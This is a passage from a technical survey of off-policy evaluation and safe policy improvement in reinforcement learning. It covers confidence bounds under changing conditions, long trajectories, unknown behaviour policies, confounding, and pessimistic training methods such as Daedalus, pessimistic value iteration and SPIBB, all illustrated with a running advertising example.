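The average value over the first four months is 0.60. If the log's frequencies match their expected values, logarithmic smoothing with $\lambda=0.055$ gives a 95% lower bound of 0.573 from all 4,000 records. That is above the threshold of 0.55, so the operator deploys a policy whose value next month will be 0.40. The bound is correct for the four-month average, and more users per month would only move it closer to 0.60.

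Using month 4 alone gives a bound of 0.43, and the operator would reject the policy. A short window reduces the influence of outdated records but makes the bound looser, and the bound still describes the past. If the operator can justify a limit on how much the value changes per month, subtracting that limit from the latest month's bound gives a valid bound for the next month. With a limit of 0.08, the bound for month 5 would be 0.35.

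Adaptive bounds differ in how much change they allow and in what they then bound:

| Bound | What may change | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Karampatziakis and colleagues | Nothing | The policy's value |
| Waudby-Smith and colleagues, constant value | Situations, if the policy's value stays the same | The policy's value |
| Waudby-Smith and colleagues, varying value | Situations and rewards | The average value so far |
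| Haddouche and Sakhi, main theorem | Nothing | The value of every candidate |
| Haddouche and Sakhi, extension | Situations | An average over past rounds |
| Biswas and Zhu | Nothing | The policy's value, approximately |

Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow new situations and rewards to depend on past situations, but not on past actions. This condition fails if earlier advertisements made users tired of B. Their bound then still covers the average reward the evaluation policy would have earned at each moment, given the actions the old policies had taken before it. If the evaluation policy had run from the start, it would have shown B at a different rate and tired users by a different amount.

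Haddouche and Sakhi's extension allows the distribution of situations to change arbitrarily from round to round and the learner to update its policy each time. The theorem bounds the average value of these policies, each judged under the conditions of its own round. The resulting training algorithm learns only from the newest batch, because older records may be out of date. Haddouche and Sakhi have not shown that the algorithm converges to a good policy.

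Comparing two policies can be more robust than estimating one value. If a holiday season lowers the value of the current policy and the candidate by the same amount, their difference stays constant and gated deployment still tests the right quantity. The comparison doesn't help in the example above, where B's decline lowers the value of the policies that use it most.

### Forecasting the next period

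An operator can estimate the new policy's value in each past period and extrapolate, instead of averaging over the past. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), Chandak, Jordan and colleagues treat the weighted returns of past trajectories as a time series and fit a smooth trend to them. They then compute a confidence interval for the forecast with the wild bootstrap, a form of resampling that allows the noise to vary over time. The new policy replaces the current one only if its forecast performance passes a test based on this interval.

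Fitting a straight line to the four monthly estimates $\hat V_1,\dots,\hat V_4$ in the example gives the forecast

$$\hat V_5=-\tfrac12\hat V_1+0\cdot\hat V_2+\tfrac12\hat V_3+\hat V_4 ,$$

which averages $-0.36+0.28+0.48=0.40$, the correct value. Its standard error is about 0.026, so the approximate 95% lower bound is 0.36, and the operator would reject the policy.

The earlier bounds relied on underestimation being safe, but underestimating month 1's value now raises the forecast because that month has a negative coefficient. Truncating large weights in the first month's log can therefore make the evaluation policy look better than it is, as can a log that lacks some of the policy's actions. An exact bound would have to combine lower bounds for the recent months with an upper bound for the first, and upper bounds on weighted returns are much harder to obtain.

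Forecasting also assumes that change follows the fitted trend, instead of assuming that nothing changes. If B's success rate fell to 0.1 next month because a competitor launched a better product, the value would be 0.16, and no analysis of the four earlier months could have predicted this drop. Delta does not include the probability of such a break from the trend.

The operator can still limit how long a bad deployment lasts by running a confidence sequence on the new policy's own rewards and withdrawing the policy once the upper bound drops below 0.55. These records have a weight of 1, so the test is fast. If the policy's value is 0.40 and the bets are well chosen, the test would take about 70 users on average.

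## What can be done when trajectories are long or the old policies are unknown?

The exact bounds described so far divide by recorded action probabilities, and for trajectories they multiply the resulting ratios over all the steps. After a hundred decisions the product can be extremely large, and a log of doctors' decisions contains no action probabilities. Most methods for these cases rely on an assumption about the environment instead.

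### How fast the weights grow

Let each trajectory repeat the running example's choice $T$ times, with one policy in charge throughout. If $T$ is even, the largest mixture weight belongs to trajectories with equal numbers of A's and B's. Both behaviour policies give such a trajectory the same probability, so its weight is

$$\frac{(0.2\times0.8)^{T/2}}{(0.9\times0.1)^{T/2}}=\left(\tfrac43\right)^{T}.$$

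| Steps | Largest own-policy weight | Largest mixture weight | Mean squared mixture weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.36 |
| 20 | $10^{18}$ | 315 | 15 |
| 100 | $2\times10^{90}$ | $3\times10^{12}$ | 75,000 |

Mixture weighting delays the exponential growth of the mean squared weight but does not remove it. Over a long trajectory, one can tell from the actions which policy produced them, and the average probability is then half the probability under that policy. From that point the mean squared weight grows by a factor of about 10/9 per step, the same rate as with policy 2's records alone. At 100 steps, mixture weighting is about as precise as discarding policy 1's batch.

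The log contains too few runs that look like the evaluation policy's. In 100 steps, the evaluation policy takes A at least 20 times in more than half of its runs. Policy 2 does so in about 0.2% of its runs, or about one in 500. If every return were 1, the estimate from 1,000 trajectories would have a standard error of about 8.7. No inequality can give a useful bound from that estimate. However, a small pilot of the evaluation policy still caps the mixture weights, however long the trajectories are.

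### Weighting each reward only by earlier actions

Per-decision weighting, which leaves out the factors for actions taken after a reward, gives

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_{it}\prod_{u=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_{iu}\mid s_{iu})}{\pi_b(a_{iu}\mid s_{iu})}.$$

For policy 2's records, with 100 steps and a reward of 1/100 at every step, the mean square of a trajectory's contribution falls from about 37,600 to about 715. Shortening the trajectory by 38 steps would have the same effect. But the last rewards are still multiplied by the full product, and the mean square still grows with trajectory length at the same rate. If the only reward comes at the end, as with a patient's survival, there is no gain.

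Discounting can stop the growth. If the reward at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$, the discounted weight for policy 2's records has a mean square of $(\gamma^2\times10/9)^t$, which shrinks as $t$ increases if $\gamma$ is below about 0.95. For policy 1's records, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.39, so rewards after the first few steps would count for almost nothing.

### From trajectories to situation–action pairs

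A trajectory weight depends on how likely the entire history was, but often the history doesn't matter. If the next situation and the reward depend only on the current situation and action (the Markov property), the evaluation policy's value depends only on how often it reaches each situation and what it does there.

Suppose a visit at step $t$, counting from 0, is worth $\gamma^t$. For each situation–action pair $x=(s,a)$, let $\omega(x)$ be the expected discounted number of visits under the evaluation policy, divided by the share of log entries that show this pair. Then

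$$V(\pi_e)=\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[\omega(x)\,r\big].$$

The repeated example has only one situation, so if the value is the average reward per step, the weights are 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B, whether the run has one step or a hundred. The weight of 1.6 replaces the earlier weight of $3\times10^{12}$.

With more than one situation, nobody knows $\omega$, because visits depend on the environment. But visits have to balance. The expected number of visits to a pair equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from other pairs. Written with an arbitrary test function $f$, the condition is

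$$\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[\omega(x)\,\big(f(x)-\gamma f(x')\big)\big]=\mathbb E_{\text{start}}[f(x)],$$

where $x'$ is the next recorded situation together with an action drawn afresh from the evaluation policy. Every term except $\omega$ can be computed from the log, the evaluation policy and the distribution of starting situations. An algorithm can therefore search for the weights that come closest to satisfying the condition for many test functions at once. For runs of fixed length, the user adds the step number to the situation.

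Situation–action weighting requires the Markov property, which trajectory weighting does not. Suppose B succeeds 70% of the time after an A but only 30% of the time after another B, because users tire of it, and the situation recorded in the log does not include the previous action. In policy 1's records, a B at the second step usually follows an A, so situation–action weighting would estimate the second step's value at 0.61. The true value under the evaluation policy is 0.38, because that policy mostly repeats B. Collecting more data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

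### Treating pooled logs as the work of one policy

With several behaviour policies, the simplest approach is to forget which policy produced which record. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, justify this for situation–action data. If policy $j$ supplied a share $w_j$ of the records and meets situation $s$ with frequency $d_j(s)$, the pooled log looks as if a single mixed policy had produced it:

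$$\pi_0(a\mid s)=\sum_j\frac{w_j\,d_j(s)}{\sum_k w_k\,d_k(s)}\,\pi_j(a\mid s).$$

In each situation, the mixed policy weights each old policy by its share of the logged visits to that situation. If policy 1 made 90% of the visits, the mixed policy there is 90% policy 1, even if policies 1 and 2 supplied equal amounts of data overall.

The method, called the estimated mixture policy, fits $\pi_0$ to the pooled records by maximum likelihood, so the user doesn't need to know the old policies or how many there were. It then finds a weight for each situation through a balance condition like the one above, but for long-run average reward, and multiplies that weight by $\pi_e/\hat\pi_0$.

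The main theoretical result is that even when the user knows $\pi_0$ exactly, using the fitted version instead gives situation weights with an equal or smaller mean squared error in large samples. In the running example, the estimate with fitted probabilities is 0.2 times the observed success rate of A plus 0.8 times that of B. If the log contains too many B's, the fitted probability of B rises by the same proportion and cancels the excess. The variance therefore falls from $0.37/n$ to $0.29/n$, the minimum that Kallus and colleagues reached with a reward model.

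This requires a family of policies that includes the true $\pi_0$ and a family of weights that includes the true weights. The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because $\pi_0$ also depends on visit frequencies and can be more complicated than any policy in the mix. Chen and colleagues also argue that pooling yields the lowest-variance combination of the batches, but this is not true in general, because inverse-variance weighting did better than mixture weighting when every reward was 1.

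The experiments covered three tasks with discrete actions, including a simulated taxi with 2,000 possible states, and a pendulum. With one behaviour policy, the method had a lower error at every sample size than both step-wise importance sampling and the same procedure with exact probabilities. An alternative that learns weights for state–action pairs directly, without using the policy, did better than the method with little data and worse with more. With several behaviour policies, pooling beat averaging separate estimates with equal weights, but this is a weak baseline because equal weights ignore how precise each estimate is.

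The result is still only a best estimate, which may be too high or too low. Truncating the weights no longer makes it err low, because the fitted weights may already be wrong.

### Bounds from the Bellman equation

To get a bound without behaviour probabilities, one can start from the values of actions. Let $q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total reward when the first action in situation $s$ is $a$ and the evaluation policy makes all later choices. The true $q$ satisfies the Bellman equation

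$$q(x)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\,q(x')\mid x\big],$$

and the policy's value is the average of $q$ over starting situations and the evaluation policy's first actions. For each record, define the residual

$$e_i(q)=q(x_i)-r_i-\gamma\,q(x_i').$$

At the true $q$, the residual averages zero for every situation and action, whoever chose the action. The old policies' probabilities don't appear.

Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, turn this into a bound. They keep every function $q$ whose residuals are small enough to be noise, and take the one that gives the policy the lowest value. The measure of size needs care, because squared residuals stay above zero even at the true $q$ and can be smallest at a wrong function when the next situation is random. They use a kernel $k(x,\bar x)$, which measures how similar two pairs are, and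 compute

$$\mathcal L(q)^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}e_i(q)\,k(x_i,x_j)\,e_j(q).$$

Among similar records, positive and negative noise cancels, while a systematic error does not. The lower bound is

$$L=\min_{q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_{\text{start}}[q(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal L(q)\le\varepsilon .$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ is chosen so that the true $q$ satisfies the constraint with probability at least $1-\delta$. If it does, and it also belongs to the class $\mathcal Q$, the minimum is at most $V(\pi_e)$, because the objective equals $V(\pi_e)$ at the true $q$.

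The class $\mathcal Q$ consists of weighted sums of similarity functions (kernels), with a limit on a norm that measures how sharply the sum can vary. Standard software can then do the search by minimising a linear function of the weights under two quadratic constraints. To save time, the user can replace the kernel with a small number of features. Fewer features give a tighter interval but make it more likely that the true $q$ lies outside the class.

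The running example is small enough to solve by hand. Take $\gamma=0$, and let $k$ be 1 for two records of the same action and 0 otherwise. With 500 records of each action and success rates equal to their expected values,

$$\mathcal L(q)^2=\tfrac14(q_A-0.4)^2+\tfrac14(q_B-0.7)^2 .$$

The permitted functions form a disc around the point $(0.4,\,0.7)$, and the bound is the lowest value of $0.2q_A+0.8q_B$ on that disc. The original threshold allows $\mathcal L^2$ to reach about 0.123, which gives a lower bound of only 0.06.

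Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, prove a much tighter threshold,

$$\varepsilon_n=\sqrt{\frac{2c\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is an upper limit on the squared residual at the true $q$ times $k(x,x)$. In the example $c=1$, so $\mathcal L^2$ can be at most 0.0074 and the bound rises to 0.50. Halving the width now takes four times as much data instead of sixteen times.

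Long trajectories help here, whereas they made the bound worse with trajectory weights. With 1,000 runs of 20 steps, the log holds 20,000 records of single choices, and the bound on the average reward per step is 0.61.

The proof's only condition on how the data were logged is that, given the past, each reward and next situation follows the environment's usual response to the current situation and action. The bound therefore holds when the actions come from any number of unknown policies, including policies that changed in response to earlier results (adaptive logging).

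### A second form of the same bound

Stopping the minimisation early is dangerous. If the software returns a $q$ that is not quite the lowest, the reported lower bound is too high. Feng, Tang and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the problem in terms of weights. For any weight function $\omega$ in the space that belongs to the kernel,

$$L(\omega)=\frac1n\sum_i\omega(x_i)\,r_i\;-\;I(\omega)\;-\;\varepsilon_n\|\omega\| .$$

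The first term is the weighted average reward. The second, $I(\omega)$, is the largest amount by which the weights violate the balance condition for any $q$ in the class, in the direction that would make the estimate too high. The third allows for noise and grows with the size of the weights. Every choice of $\omega$ gives a valid bound, so a rough optimisation makes the bound looser but still valid.

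In the running example, weights of 0.4 and 1.6 satisfy the balance condition, so $I(\omega)=0$. The norm is $\sqrt{0.4^2+1.6^2}\approx1.65$, and the bound is $0.64-0.086\times1.65\approx0.50$, the same as before. The best weights are the mixture weights, even though the calculation didn't use any behaviour policy's probabilities.

Feng and colleagues tested this form on two balancing tasks and a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with $\delta=0.1$. The intervals contained the true value in all 50 trials in each environment. On the pendulum task, they almost never missed it even when the user allowed a much higher error rate, so the method is quite conservative. Importance weighting with the empirical Bernstein inequality gave far wider intervals. A bootstrap of fitted value functions gave tighter intervals, but in one environment they missed the true value in every trial.

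Another test used data pooled from five behaviour policies. Each mixed the evaluation policy with another policy, in shares of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80%. Intervals from the pooled log shrank steadily as records accumulated. Intervals from single-policy logs did too, and they were shorter the closer the policy was to the evaluation policy. The test measured the length of the intervals but not how often they were wrong. For a fixed number of records, it made little difference whether they came from a few long trajectories or many short ones.

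### What the class of functions has to contain

If $q$ were unrestricted, the interval would stretch from minus infinity to plus infinity whenever the log missed a possible starting situation. A log always misses some in a continuous space, and the data alone cannot show what would happen in them. The bound therefore depends on the assumption that the true $q$ belongs to $\mathcal Q$, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge cannot be fully checked.

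A poor class can produce a false bound. Suppose the evaluation policy always takes A, with a true value of 0.4, and the user's class assumes that A and B are equally good. With 250 records of each action, the permitted range for their common value is 0.47 to 0.63, so the reported 95% lower bound is 0.47, which is above the true value.

The data sometimes reveal such a mistake. With 500 records of each action, no common value satisfies the constraint, so the user can reject the class with an error rate of at most $\delta$. A class can pass this test and still be wrong, as the case with fewer records shows.

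A larger class is more likely to contain the true $q$ but gives a wider interval. In the main experiments, the norm limit was ten times the norm of a fitted value function. In a synthetic problem with a known $q$, raising the limit to 100 times the true norm widened the interval greatly when there were few records, but much less when there were more than about 2,000. The user may choose $\mathcal Q$ after looking at the data, as long as it contains the true $q$, but the kernel in the loss has to be fixed beforehand or come from separate data.

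CoinDICE (Dai and colleagues, 2020) uses another family of methods that learn situation–action weights without the old policies to build a confidence interval. According to Feng and colleagues, its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and it assumes independent records. Consecutive steps of a trajectory generally violate that assumption.

### A formula for linear value functions

If $q$ is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the user can compute a bound without searching over functions. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, estimate $q$ by regression, starting with the last step and working backwards. The estimate $\hat v$ for a run with steps 0 to $H$ then differs from the true value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by at most

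$$\beta\sum_{h=0}^{H}(H-h+1)\sqrt{\hat\nu_h^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\nu_h}.$$

The vector $\hat\nu_h$ estimates the average features at step $h$ under the evaluation policy, and the matrix $\hat\Sigma$ records how often each combination of features occurs in the log. The square root is small if the log contains plenty of data in the feature directions that are common under the evaluation policy. The factor $H-h+1$ is the largest total reward still possible from step $h$, and $\beta$ depends on $d$, $\delta$, $H$ and the logarithm of the number of records. Subtracting the whole expression from $\hat v$ gives the lower bound.

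The records can come from unknown policies that adapt over time, but the condition on the function class is stricter than before. The true $q$ must be linear in the features, and the expected next-step value of every function in the class must also belong to the class. The second requirement is an assumption about how the environment moves between situations.

For independent runs, Duan and Wang prove that the regression's error has nearly the best possible size,

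$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2}{N}},$$

up to constants and smaller terms, where $N$ is the number of recorded transitions. The quantity $1+\chi^2$ measures the mismatch between the log and the evaluation policy, but only as far as functions in the class can detect it. In the running example it is 1.36, the mean squared mixture weight for a single step. The amount of data needed grows roughly as the cube of the horizon instead of exponentially.

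The computable bound is much looser than this rate suggests. For a single step of the running example, with the two actions as features and ordinary regularisation, the version for discounted rewards subtracts about 2.5 from an estimate of 0.64. Raising the lower bound to the threshold of 0.55 would take around 3 million records. The formula may be useful for comparing how well the log covers different policies, but not for approving a policy with a log of ordinary size.

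### Resampling a model of the environment

The model-based bootstrap in *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) is easy to apply and often gives a much tighter bound. It resamples the log like the ordinary bootstrap. For each of the 2,000 resampled logs, the user fits a model of how situations follow from actions, simulates the evaluation policy in that model, and uses the policy's average return in place of the average weighted return.

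This method doesn't use the probabilities of past actions. Hanna and colleagues suggested in 2017, before the Bellman-based bounds appeared, that it may be the only way to get an interval from medical records when the treatment policies are unknown. They assume one behaviour policy, but a model of how the environment responds to each action can also be fitted to data from several policies, provided the environment is the same.

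In the running example, the simplest model uses only the success rate of each action, and it gives a bound of about 0.61. That is higher than any exact bound from the same 1,000 records, but its 95% confidence level is approximate. The bound also accounts only for uncertainty that resampling can reveal. If users tire of B and the model ignores the previous action, all 2,000 models have the same error, and their estimates cluster closely around a wrong value.

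Hanna and colleagues tested the method in mountain car and in a task where a moving point has to avoid cliffs. Its bounds were much tighter than those from bootstrapped importance weights with the same data. The error rates stayed near or below 5%, except when a log had as few as two trajectories. In mountain car, they stayed low partly because the model cautiously assumed that an untried action leaves the car where it is.

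They also gave the cliff task a model of the wrong form. The bound settled at a value that was too low, even with more data. In another environment, the same kind of error could make it too high. They derive a limit on the bias, but it scales with the largest possible return and is too loose to subtract from the bound. They suggest testing the model's predictions on held-out data, using importance weights to emphasise what the evaluation policy would do. This check also requires the old policies' probabilities, so it isn't available when those are unknown.

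The methods' bounds hold under different conditions. The last column assumes 1,000 one-step records whose frequencies match their expected values.

| Method | What the user has to get right | Lower bound in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic smoothing, mixture weights | Past action probabilities | 0.585 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2020 | Class containing the true $q$ | 0.06 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2021 | Class containing the true $q$ | 0.50 |
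| Duan and Wang | Linear class that also fits the dynamics | below 0 |
| Hanna and colleagues | Model of the environment (approximate 95%) | 0.61 |

Only the method in the first row avoids modelling the environment. There is little reason to model it when trajectories are short and the probabilities were logged. At 100 steps, modelling may be the only option, and the stated 95% confidence then holds only if the assumed class or model is correct.

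### Estimated action probabilities

A user can also estimate the missing probabilities and use the importance-weighted bounds described earlier. If an estimated probability is too low, the weight is too high, and the lower bound may exceed the policy's true value. If every estimate is 5% too low, the weight of a 20-step trajectory is 2.8 times too large, and that of a 100-step trajectory is 169 times too large. Chen and colleagues' result concerns the accuracy of an estimate in large samples when the assumed family of policies is correct, so it does not rule out such errors.

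It is safe to divide by an upper limit on each probability, because this can only reduce a non-negative weighted return. Suppose the user estimates the average policy in the running example from 1,000 separate records and uses half of $\delta$ for upper limits on its two probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 0.547 for each, instead of 0.5. With the other half of $\delta$, logarithmic smoothing gives a bound of about 0.53, compared with 0.585 when the probabilities are known. If there are many situations, the user needs limits for each one, which again requires a model of how the old policies behaved.

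### Unrecorded reasons for past actions

The problem is harder when the people who chose the actions knew something that the log does not contain. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose half the patients in a log are mildly ill and half are severely ill, and the doctors could see this but did not record it.

| | Mild | Severe | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
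| Success with B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Share given B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The true success rates over all patients are the same as in the running example, so the evaluation policy's value is still 0.64. But doctors gave B mainly to patients who were likely to recover, so in the log B succeeds 82% of the time and A only 28%. Half the recorded actions are B, so the user divides by 0.5 when computing the importance weights. The estimate averages 0.71, and with 1,000 records logarithmic smoothing gives a supposed 95% lower bound of 0.65, which is above the true value.

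If the log had included severity, the user could have divided by 0.8 or 0.2 and gotten the right answer. Without it, the user can't detect the problem from the data. The Bellman-based bounds and the fitted models also fail, because they estimate that B succeeds 82% of the time.

If the evaluation policy does not use the hidden factor, a worst-case bound can be computed without knowing anything about that factor. No true action probability exceeds 1, so dividing the evaluation policy's probability by 1 never makes a weight too large. Each successful A then counts 0.2 and each successful B 0.8, and the average is 0.36. This bound is valid but very cautious, because it assumes every patient would have failed on the treatment they did not receive.

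To get something more useful, the user can limit how strongly the hidden factor affected decisions. Let $p$ be the probability of an action given only what the log records. Assume that the hidden factor changes the odds of the action, $p/(1-p)$, by at most a factor of $\Gamma$ in either direction. The true probability is then at most

$$p_{\max}=\frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}.$$

Dividing by $p_{\max}$ gives weights that are never too high, and logarithmic smoothing applies to them directly. A tighter version uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true probability, taken as 0 where the action was not taken, must average 1 over all records. It computes the lowest value that any permitted set of true probabilities could give, which puts small weights on successes and large ones on failures.

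In this example, the doctors' behaviour corresponds to $\Gamma=4$, since the odds of B are 4 for mild patients and 1/4 for severe ones, compared with 1 overall. With unlimited data, the tighter version gives:

| Permitted $\Gamma$ | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 0.36 |

With a real log, the bound must also allow for sampling error. The user cannot determine the right $\Gamma$ from the data, and has to justify a value using knowledge of how people made the decisions. It is often more practical to report the largest $\Gamma$ at which the bound still meets the threshold. Here the policy passes for values up to just under 3, and someone who knows the clinic can judge whether an unrecorded factor could have tripled the odds of a treatment.

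Long trajectories make this much harder, because a hidden factor may influence every decision. With $p=0.5$ and $\Gamma=1.1$, dividing by $p_{\max}$ instead of $p$ reduces the weight by less than 5% at a single step, but by a factor of 2.5 over 20 steps and about 100 over 100 steps.

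## How are lower bounds used to choose or train a policy?

The bounds described so far evaluate a policy that someone has already proposed. Usually the operator also has to find that policy, and pessimism can help in two ways. During training, a penalty can lower the estimated value of actions that the logged data cover poorly, so that the algorithm avoids them. This makes the trained policy more likely to be safe, but it does not show that the policy reaches the safety threshold. After training, the operator can test one finished policy by computing a lower confidence bound on its value, then approve or reject the policy based on that bound.

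Suppose that in the running example both behaviour policies also took a third action, C, in 0.5% of cases, and that C succeeded in four of the five records that contain it. An algorithm that chooses the action with the highest observed success rate would pick C, at 0.8, over B, at 0.7. But even if C's true success rate were only 0.5, five tries would produce at least four successes 19% of the time.

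A common penalty subtracts $c/\sqrt{n_a}$ from the success rate of an action with $n_a$ records. With about 500 records of B, the algorithm switches from C to B once $c$ exceeds about 0.25. By Hoeffding's inequality, the penalised rates of all three actions are valid bounds at $\delta=0.05$ only if $c$ is about 1.55. Training runs just as smoothly when $c$ is far too small for the bounds to be valid.

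### Searching on one part of the log and testing on the rest

The policy improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses pessimism both in the search and in the test:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use only the search set to find a single candidate policy.
3. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the test set, once. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the threshold $\tau$, and otherwise return "no solution found".

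In the second step, the algorithm uses the search set to predict the lower bound $\hat L(\pi)$ that the test set will give for each policy it considers, much as it does when choosing a truncation limit. With $\hat V(\pi)$ for the estimated value, it then maximises

$$f(\pi)=\begin{cases}\hat V(\pi)&\text{if }\hat L(\pi)\ge\tau,\\[2pt]\hat L(\pi)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated value among those it predicts will pass. If it predicts that none will pass, it picks the one that comes closest to passing.

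The candidate depends only on the search set, so it counts as a fixed policy when evaluated on the test set, and the deployment rule's guarantee applies. The search can cover millions of policies without dividing delta among them. It can also use biased estimates or a bad model, since a poor search only makes rejection more likely. The trajectories can come from several behaviour policies, but with mixture weighting, the search and test sets must contain the same proportion of trajectories from each policy.

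In the example with action C, the search set has 200 records and would typically contain C once. If that record is a success, its weight of 200 gives the policy "always C" an estimated value of 1, so a search for the highest estimate proposes this policy. The test set contains about four more records of C, and if three of them are successes, even logarithmic smoothing with the best possible $\lambda$ gives a bound of only 0.12. The operator then has no policy that passes the test, although "always B" would have passed. A search that predicts the bound instead rules out "always C" because its variance is so high. For "always B", Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of about 0.61 from the 800 test records and 0.62 from all 1,000, so setting data aside lowers the bound by only about 0.01.

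With few trajectories, the search can still overfit and propose a candidate that it expects to pass easily but that then fails. Thomas and colleagues reduce this risk by considering only mixtures of the initial policy $\pi_0$ and a new policy $\pi$,

$$\alpha\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a\mid s),$$

and choosing $\alpha$ by cross-validation within the search set. If $\alpha=0.5$ and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the candidate's probability has to lie between 0.2 and 0.7. In mountain car, this allowed approved improvements with 400 trajectories instead of 900 when the test used the truncation theorem.

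### Why the test set can be used only once

If the candidate policy depends on the test data, its weighted returns are no longer unbiased estimates of its value. Suppose a test set holds 800 users, each in a different situation. The behaviour policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and both actions succeed half the time for everyone, so every policy has a value of 0.5. A policy built from this test set could repeat the logged action where it succeeded and take the other action where it failed. About 400 records would then have a weighted reward of 2 and the rest would have 0, for an average of about 1.0. Hoeffding's inequality would give a "95% lower bound" of about 0.91.

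Thomas and colleagues also propose Daedalus, which repeats the procedure. It runs the best approved policy, adds the new trajectories to both sets and tests a new candidate. It discards the test set after each approved change, so the probability of wrongly approving a policy is at most $\delta$ in each round. Over $k$ rounds, the probability of at least one wrong approval can reach $k\delta$. To keep the total below $\delta$, an operator can use $\delta/2$ in the first round, $\delta/4$ in the second, and so on.

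A second version, Daedalus2, keeps the old test data. Past test results then affect which policy runs next, and so affect the new search data and later candidates. The guarantee is exact only until the policy first changes. Thomas and colleagues still recommend this version because they consider the effect small and the test set keeps growing.

Their experiments support this choice, at least in simple problems. Although Daedalus2 reuses test data, its error rates stayed far below the permitted 5% with all three kinds of bound. The advertising results contain no errors but come from only ten trials, so they are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%.

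Repeated improvement with Daedalus2 also made better use of the data than a single search. With 200 mountain-car trajectories and one of the approximate bounds, Daedalus2 reached an average normalised return between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for the single search. Each approved policy collects data from better parts of the problem, which makes the next improvement easier to certify.

### Pessimistic value iteration

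Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show what a penalty can achieve during training. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At step $t$ it estimates the reward plus the value of the next situation, and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_t$:

$$\hat q_t(s,a)=\hat{\mathbb E}\big[r_t+\hat v_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s,a\big]-\Gamma_t(s,a),\qquad \hat v_t(s)=\max_a\hat q_t(s,a).$$

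The trained policy $\hat\pi$ takes the action with the highest $\hat q_t$. The theorem requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error for every step, situation and action at once. Then, with $\pi^*$ for the best possible policy,

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\hat v_1(s_1)\big]\;\ge\;V(\pi^*)-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_t(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

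The first inequality holds because the penalty cancels any overestimate. The second holds because estimation error can lower the estimated value of the best policy's actions by up to $\Gamma_t$, and the penalty lowers it by another $\Gamma_t$. The loss is therefore at most $2\Gamma_t$ per step.

The sum includes only the situations and actions that the best policy reaches, so missing data on anything else doesn't weaken the guarantee. In the example with three actions, Hoeffding's inequality gives penalties of about 0.07 for A and B and 0.69 for C. If B is the best action, the trained policy loses at most 0.14, however few records of C there are. If C is the best action and succeeds 90% of the time, the algorithm still chooses B, and the limit on the loss is 1.38, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1. An algorithm without a penalty would need good data on every action,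 because a large error on any of them could make it choose a worse action.

The proof holds for data from several behaviour policies, including ones that changed in response to earlier results, and does not use their action probabilities. It relies instead on a correct model of the environment or the value function, as do the methods based on the Bellman equation.

By the first inequality, $\mathbb E[\hat v_1(s_1)]$ is in theory a lower bound on the trained policy's value, provided the penalty is large enough for the chosen $\delta$. When values are linear in known features, the penalty is $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, where $\phi$ contains the features of the situation and action, and $\Lambda$ records how often the log contains each combination of features. The theorem leaves a constant in $\beta$ unspecified. Practitioners usually tune $\beta$ for good performance, which gives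 a useful training method without a stated confidence level.

### Keeping the old policy where data is scarce

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) changes the old policy only where the log has enough data. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced it in a 2019 paper of the same name. If an action was recorded in a situation fewer than $N_{\min}$ times, a threshold the user sets, the new policy must keep the old policy's probability of taking that action there. It can move the remaining probability to whichever action with enough records looks best in a model fitted to the log.

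Suppose the old policy takes A with probability 0.10, B with 0.89 and C with 0.01, and $N_{\min}=50$. If the data contain only five records of C, SPIBB requires the new policy to keep C's probability at 0.01. The new policy can move all of A's probability to B, which gives 0.99 for B. Pessimistic value iteration would instead stop using C. SPIBB keeps C at its old probability because the operator already accepts the old policy as a whole.

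For a finite number of situations and actions, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_{\min}}$. The minimum count $N_{\min}$ that the theorem requires for a small margin is usually far too high to be practical, so users treat it as a tuning parameter. The method also needs one known baseline policy, so if the log comes from several policies, the operator has to choose one to fall back on.

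### Explicit limits on cost

With a cost limit $c$, training algorithms usually maximise the value minus a multiple of the excess cost,

$$V(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-c\big),$$

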